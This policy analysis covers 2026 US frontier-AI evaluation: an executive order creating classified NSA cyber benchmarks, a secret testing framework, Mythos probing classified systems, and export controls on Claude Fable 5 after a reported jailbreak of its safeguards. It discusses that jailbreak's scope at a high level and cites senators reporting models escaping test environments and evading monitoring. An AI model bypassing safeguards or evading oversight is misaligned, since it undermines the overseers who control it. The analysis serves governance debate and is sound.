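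Every assessment of an individual model that NIST lists for 2026 covers a Chinese model. CAISI can publish these freely because the models are public, whereas a report on an unreleased American model could reveal a company's secrets. There may also be a political reason. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any pause either ended quickly or did not cover Chinese models.

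Voluntary access can also end for reasons unrelated to the developer. When the US government restricted foreign use of Anthropic's newest models in June, AISI was among those that lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*. AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by late July, but the episode still supports Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that countries without a leading developer can lose access within days to models they need for cyber defence.

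### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after withdrawing an earlier version over concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process that works as follows:

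1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) create a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA is the main US electronic intelligence agency, and CISA defends civilian government networks.
2. They set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
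4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The arrangement has to protect the model's security and the company's intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as the month before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on March 31, the government could have it from March 1. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the public release.

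The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best models' horizon would grow by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A developer can keep working on its next model while it waits, but a rival that skips the process could reach customers first.

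The threshold concerns only cyber ability, so a model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order gives CAISI no formal part in designating models. The Commerce Department, which the May draft had left out, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

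The government can treat a high score as a reason both to limit a designated model's early release and to give defenders access to it. Section 2 of the order tells CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

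Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. But officials kept any powers they had under other laws, and ten days later the government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies may also feel pressure to take part. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that declines could find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it builds significant institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks.

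### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). White House staff went through it with industry the next day. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

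The order requires a classified benchmarking process, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework around that process. The framework should cover matters such as confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners, which outsiders could discuss without seeing the test questions. Allied governments have a particular interest in the framework because Axios could not establish whether any of them might qualify as trusted partners.

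In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on October 6, when two Democratic senators asked the administration how much industry had influenced it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

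On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force plans to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). By mid-October it had begun work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It has 120 days to report, so its conclusions should arrive in February 2027.

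Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton and the White House science office on October 13. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes their request that CAISI have the money and expertise to keep pace with frontier models. They also want CAISI, the Department of Energy and the National Laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to that capacity.

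The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or took other unexpected actions. That total probably includes many minor events, since Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have disclosed far fewer serious ones. The case for more testers does not depend on that total. The NSA defends government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may see a model that finds new security flaws as both a threat and a useful tool. Testers at a civilian laboratory would have no interest in using the model to break into foreign systems.

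### What did Mythos do to classified systems?

The NSA began using Mythos in spring 2026, before the order. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that CISA did not yet have the model but the NSA did, even though the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reported that the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own environments and tested it on Microsoft software. The officials behind the report did not say what flaws Mythos had found, and it was unclear whether any part of the government had used it to attack others.

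Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a much more dramatic account at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11. He said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. Warner's source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

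| | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of event** | A test by the government and Anthropic, not an outside intrusion | The rules and duration of the test |
| **Targets** | Highly sensitive, secure government systems | Which systems, and how many |
| **Result** | Some vulnerabilities found within hours, according to one official | How serious they were, and whether the model exploited any |
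| **Conditions** | Almost nothing | What access the testers started with, which other tools they used, and how much people helped |

Warner's words are a second-hand report of a conversation, and nobody has published evidence confirming the stronger claim. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later warned against taking the words literally. According to Straight Arrow, Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

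The narrower account is easy to believe, since Mythos Preview had already found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But it matters less than it seems to, because finding a flaw in a program that runs on a classified network is different from reaching that network from outside, especially if it has no internet connection. The test may show that classified systems contain flaws like those in other software, but the public cannot tell from it how easily a foreign government could use them.

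### Classified or public tests?

Keeping these tests secret has advantages. A classified test can use copies of actual government networks, flaws that only the government knows about, and intelligence about how foreign hackers work. Publishing such a test would show enemies where to look for weaknesses. Secret tasks also cannot leak into a model's training data, as ExploitBench's public flaws may have leaked into GPT-6 Astra's. And a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tune a model to score just below it.

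However, outsiders cannot find mistakes in the NSA's tests. Researchers who read transcripts and compared results from public or shared benchmarks have found impossible tasks, answers left in files that the model could open, and graders that accepted the wrong kind of success. The NSA's staff may be equally careful, but outsiders cannot check whether they gave a model enough tokens, tried hard enough to bring out its best performance, or counted a lucky success as a reliable skill.

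Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, argues that secret thresholds act as a gate that nobody can challenge. Smaller companies are also at a disadvantage if they have not seen the rules, because they can't prepare as well as developers that have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the country should rely on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

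Officials could get most of the benefits of both approaches by classifying the tasks and publishing the method. AISI already keeps most of its tasks private but reports scores, numbers of attempts and token budgets. The NSA could similarly publish the types of skill it tests, its rules for running a test and how often it designates models, without revealing any flaws. It could also let outside experts with security clearances repeat some tests. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office suggests a similar division, asking for an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy with a classified annex if necessary.

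### Voluntary or compulsory testing?

The day after Trump signed the order, Bessent told Warner that the voluntary approach struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" and disputed that the administration had weakened earlier drafts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout*. A voluntary system needs no new law and can change as quickly as the models do. It also seems to have attracted most of the leading American developers. But a company can leave when taking part puts it at a disadvantage, for instance when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

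The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that Warner used the Mythos test to argue for compulsory evaluation before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) goes further and proposes compulsory vetting to determine whether a model is safe to release, comparing this to the checks that other products must pass before sale. Sexton concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical but says that the capabilities, especially in cyber, are real.

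The comparison with other products is limited because regulators can crash a car and measure the damage, but AISI has said that outside evaluators cannot yet certify that a model is safe. This weakens the case for pass-or-fail approval much more than the case for compulsory testing. A law could require every leading developer to hand over a model for 30 days without giving the government the power to block its release. Officials would then have time to warn defenders, even if they couldn't say whether the model was safe.

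Supporters of compulsory testing also disagree about who should do it. Cantwell wants federal agencies and the National Laboratories to lead. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license and oversee outside evaluators, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that private evaluators could gradually take over some of the work, but it wants the government to approve them and keep the power to act when they fail.

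Private evaluators could add staff and expertise quickly, but a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may look for a lenient one. Government testers avoid that problem but have fewer people, and only they can run the classified tests. Using both makes sense if officials sometimes repeat the private tests to check the results.

It would be unwise to make testing both compulsory and secret. A company that can refuse to take part has some protection against an unreasonable threshold. If it can't refuse, it needs another way to challenge a decision, which would require either published rules or a court or reviewer with access to the secret evidence. The current order gives companies no new rights enforceable in court. Congress would have to settle how companies can challenge decisions before making the NSA's process compulsory.

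Neither system would let American officials test every dangerous model before its release. A foreign developer can publish a model's parameters without asking them, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Governments have to test such models quickly after release and use whatever time defenders have left.

### What do Chinese institutions publish?

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report on frontier AI risks. The report's leaders work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Chinese companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, and from several foreign organisations.

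Qiao and colleagues recommend dangerous capability evaluations before deployment when a failure could have widespread consequences that are hard to reverse. They also want developers to set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. Western frameworks contain much the same advice. Their report also assesses how well 24 countries are prepared, using 22 indicators. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking that developers keep their commitments.

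The report is evidence that prominent Chinese researchers and companies take these tests seriously, but Qiao and colleagues say that it does not represent the position of any country. It also leaves out military uses of AI, so it can't show how Chinese security agencies test models or what they have found.

Chinese universities and companies publish more specific results, such as Fudan University's AgentCyberRange study and Moonshot's hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's scores come from its own test, so a foreign government would want to repeat the measurement before relying on them.

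AISI and CAISI can fairly easily test a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards, because they can download it and remove its refusals. A Chinese laboratory usually has to test the public version of a closed American model with its safeguards on. Chinese tests may therefore underestimate the capabilities of American models more than American tests underestimate those of Chinese models.

Qiao and colleagues propose that countries coordinate their evaluations to produce evidence that others can compare and review. AISI and CAISI already do this on a small scale with their joint assessments. Other countries can't compare or review the NSA's classified results unless the agency publishes at least some of them, and a rival government would have little reason to trust a score without knowing how it was produced.

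## Why did the United States restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump's executive order called for voluntary testing, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5. The department did not publish its evidence, so most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials, and an outside expert Anthropic consulted.

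### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, to selected defenders. Outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

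*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, cites unnamed sources who say that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. According to the same report, Amazon told Anthropic first, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the administration. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11, while the Financial Times reports that he spoke to officials that Friday.

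*Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes that Friday using accounts from people briefed on the discussions. At 1:15 p.m., officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models because of an undefined national security concern. Anthropic asked what the concern was. At 5:21 p.m., it learned that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign country or foreign national.

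Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the restrictions in a letter threatening criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if that person lives in the United States. The order therefore covered green-card holders and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

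### How access returned

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

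In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, not peace treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, cites Lutnick's letter of June 30 for these commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

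Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the emergency order from CAISI's own department, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

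### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

The administration's supporters publicly said more about Anthropic's response to the jailbreak than about what the jailbreak could do. David Sacks, who had recently left a post as White House AI adviser, wrote on June 13 that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that "Dario refused." Sacks had spoken to many people about the order, so his account may be second-hand. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the New York Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

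Unnamed officials made much the same complaint as Sacks. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's unwillingness to address the problem had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026).

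Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and says the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The two sides' accounts could describe the same four hours on June 12, when officials wanted the models taken offline first and Anthropic wanted to know why before it withdrew them.

An Amazon spokesperson said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" but declined to give details. The Financial Times reported that Jassy was understood to have raised concerns about frontier models in general, not just Anthropic's. The New York Times found that several technology firms had spoken to the White House, and that Jassy's message was the most influential. None of these reports shows that Amazon asked for export controls.

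The press also reported other possible motives.

| Possible motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Access by a China-linked group** | The White House told Axios it had threatened export controls weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation with Mythos access and ties to the Chinese Communist Party. | A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without any such threat. The link to the June order rests on unnamed sources. |
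| **The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use** | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly said the episode vindicated the Pentagon's break with the company. | An unnamed White House official said the two disputes were unrelated. |
| **Poor personal relations** | Unnamed sources told Axios that Anthropic seemed dismissive and did not know how to talk to the administration. | This could explain the speed of the order without being the reason for it. |

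The jailbreak alone does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Approved defenders already used that model without its cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Concern about who had access to Mythos 5 would better explain its inclusion. Officials may also have restricted both because they share the same underlying model.

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said the company "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

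### What did the bypass allow?

Officials feared that users could get around safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Ramkumar added that few specifics were public. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that bypassing the safeguards gave access to the cyber capabilities of the underlying Mythos model.

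Anthropic disagreed. In its first statement, it said it had seen a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The later account sounds more serious, but Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's unpublished report at Anthropic's request. She sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and says Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the model's behaviour as ordinary defensive work.

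| Question | Anthropic and Moussouris | Officials and press accounts of their concerns |
|---|---|---|
| **How broad was the bypass?** | Narrow, and limited to routine defensive tasks | Broad enough to threaten safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| **How severe and new were the flaws?** | Simple and minor, and either already known or planted for the test | No detailed public account |
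| **Could freely available models find them?** | Yes, including an open-weight model | Several unnamed officials agreed that GPT-5.5 had the same abilities |
| **How much skill did it take?** | Several manual steps after the model had answered | No detailed public account |

Public evidence fairly clearly answers only the question about other models, and it favours Anthropic. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the unnamed officials who called Amazon's document misleading did not. On this evidence, the marginal risk from what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero.

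These tests can't show how much more the bypass might have allowed. A task that even Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to show whether a jailbroken Fable 5 is better than other models. Neither side has published a more informative test, which would use the same bypass on harder problems, such as those in ExploitBench, and compare the score with that of Mythos 5.

Kahn also reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. This was true of the flaws in Amazon's report but too strong as a general claim, since Mythos Preview had far outperformed GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 does this work better than any other model. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are evidence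 about AI models in general more than about this jailbreak.

It is still uncertain how broad the bypass was. Anthropic says it unlocked one kind of behaviour, but such a bypass can still work on many programs. Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders, which suggests that it was not confined to a few unusual cases. She was partly right, because Anthropic did block the specific technique, but doing so caused more false alarms for programmers.

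The evidence on the flaws is better but comes mainly from Moussouris and Anthropic. The demonstration did no direct harm because the flaws were known or planted, but an attacker using the same method could have found new or more serious ones.

Getting the model to respond took little skill, but the researchers had to work by hand to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes. Nobody has published a trial of whether a novice could do that work, or of how much more work a real attack would require.

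The public case for an emergency shutdown is weak, but the government may have had stronger evidence that it kept secret. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and offered to hold a classified meeting. They also asked whether the Commerce Department had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

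### Export control as a response to a jailbreak

Export controls restrict access by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for everyone. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, it could have left Fable 5 online for Americans, and American criminals could still have used the jailbreak, while allied governments would have lost a tool for defending their networks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called export control "very poorly suited to what they are trying to do" for this reason. She also pointed out that developers cannot fully prevent jailbreaks and that rival models probably had similar abilities.

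Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", and called it "cartoonish" either way. Kahn reports that Ball thought the government was contradicting itself by being willing to sell advanced AI chips to China but not to let the British use American models.

Moussouris argued that the controls would not stop attackers for long, because many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which supports her prediction. Even a short delay can help defenders, but this order also took the models away from defenders.

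The best defence of the order is that it was fast. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) explains an export lawyer's reasoning that officials who think foreigners may be gaining access to a dangerous technology should stop the export first and settle the technical arguments later. Suspending a hosted model is reversible, unlike a successful attack. This is a good argument for a brief pause while experts check a report, but it is less persuasive for an 18-day shutdown, since Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already reproduced the results with other models.

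CyberScoop's *Anthropic disables new models after government calls them a national security concern* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thought targeted controls on model access could be legitimate but called the worldwide restriction "highly questionable" and the rule for foreigners inside the United States "just absurd". The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, supported the order and wrote that some things mattered more than revenue.

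Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to issue the letter. Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, called the government's position "facially plausible" in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises the objection that the letter restricted the models themselves, but users of a hosted model receive only its outputs. The department has previously held that potential access to controlled technology does not count as releasing it.

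Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process for it. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is plausible, since AISI regularly finds even universal jailbreaks. After the controls ended, Fortune (2026) argued that the United States still had what was essentially a licensing regime for frontier models.

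The Atlantic Council's analysis recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and notice to Congress within 48 hours. It also recommends that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The time limit would not have affected Fable 5, which was available again within three weeks. A written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to state what the jailbreak allowed that GPT-5.5 did not.
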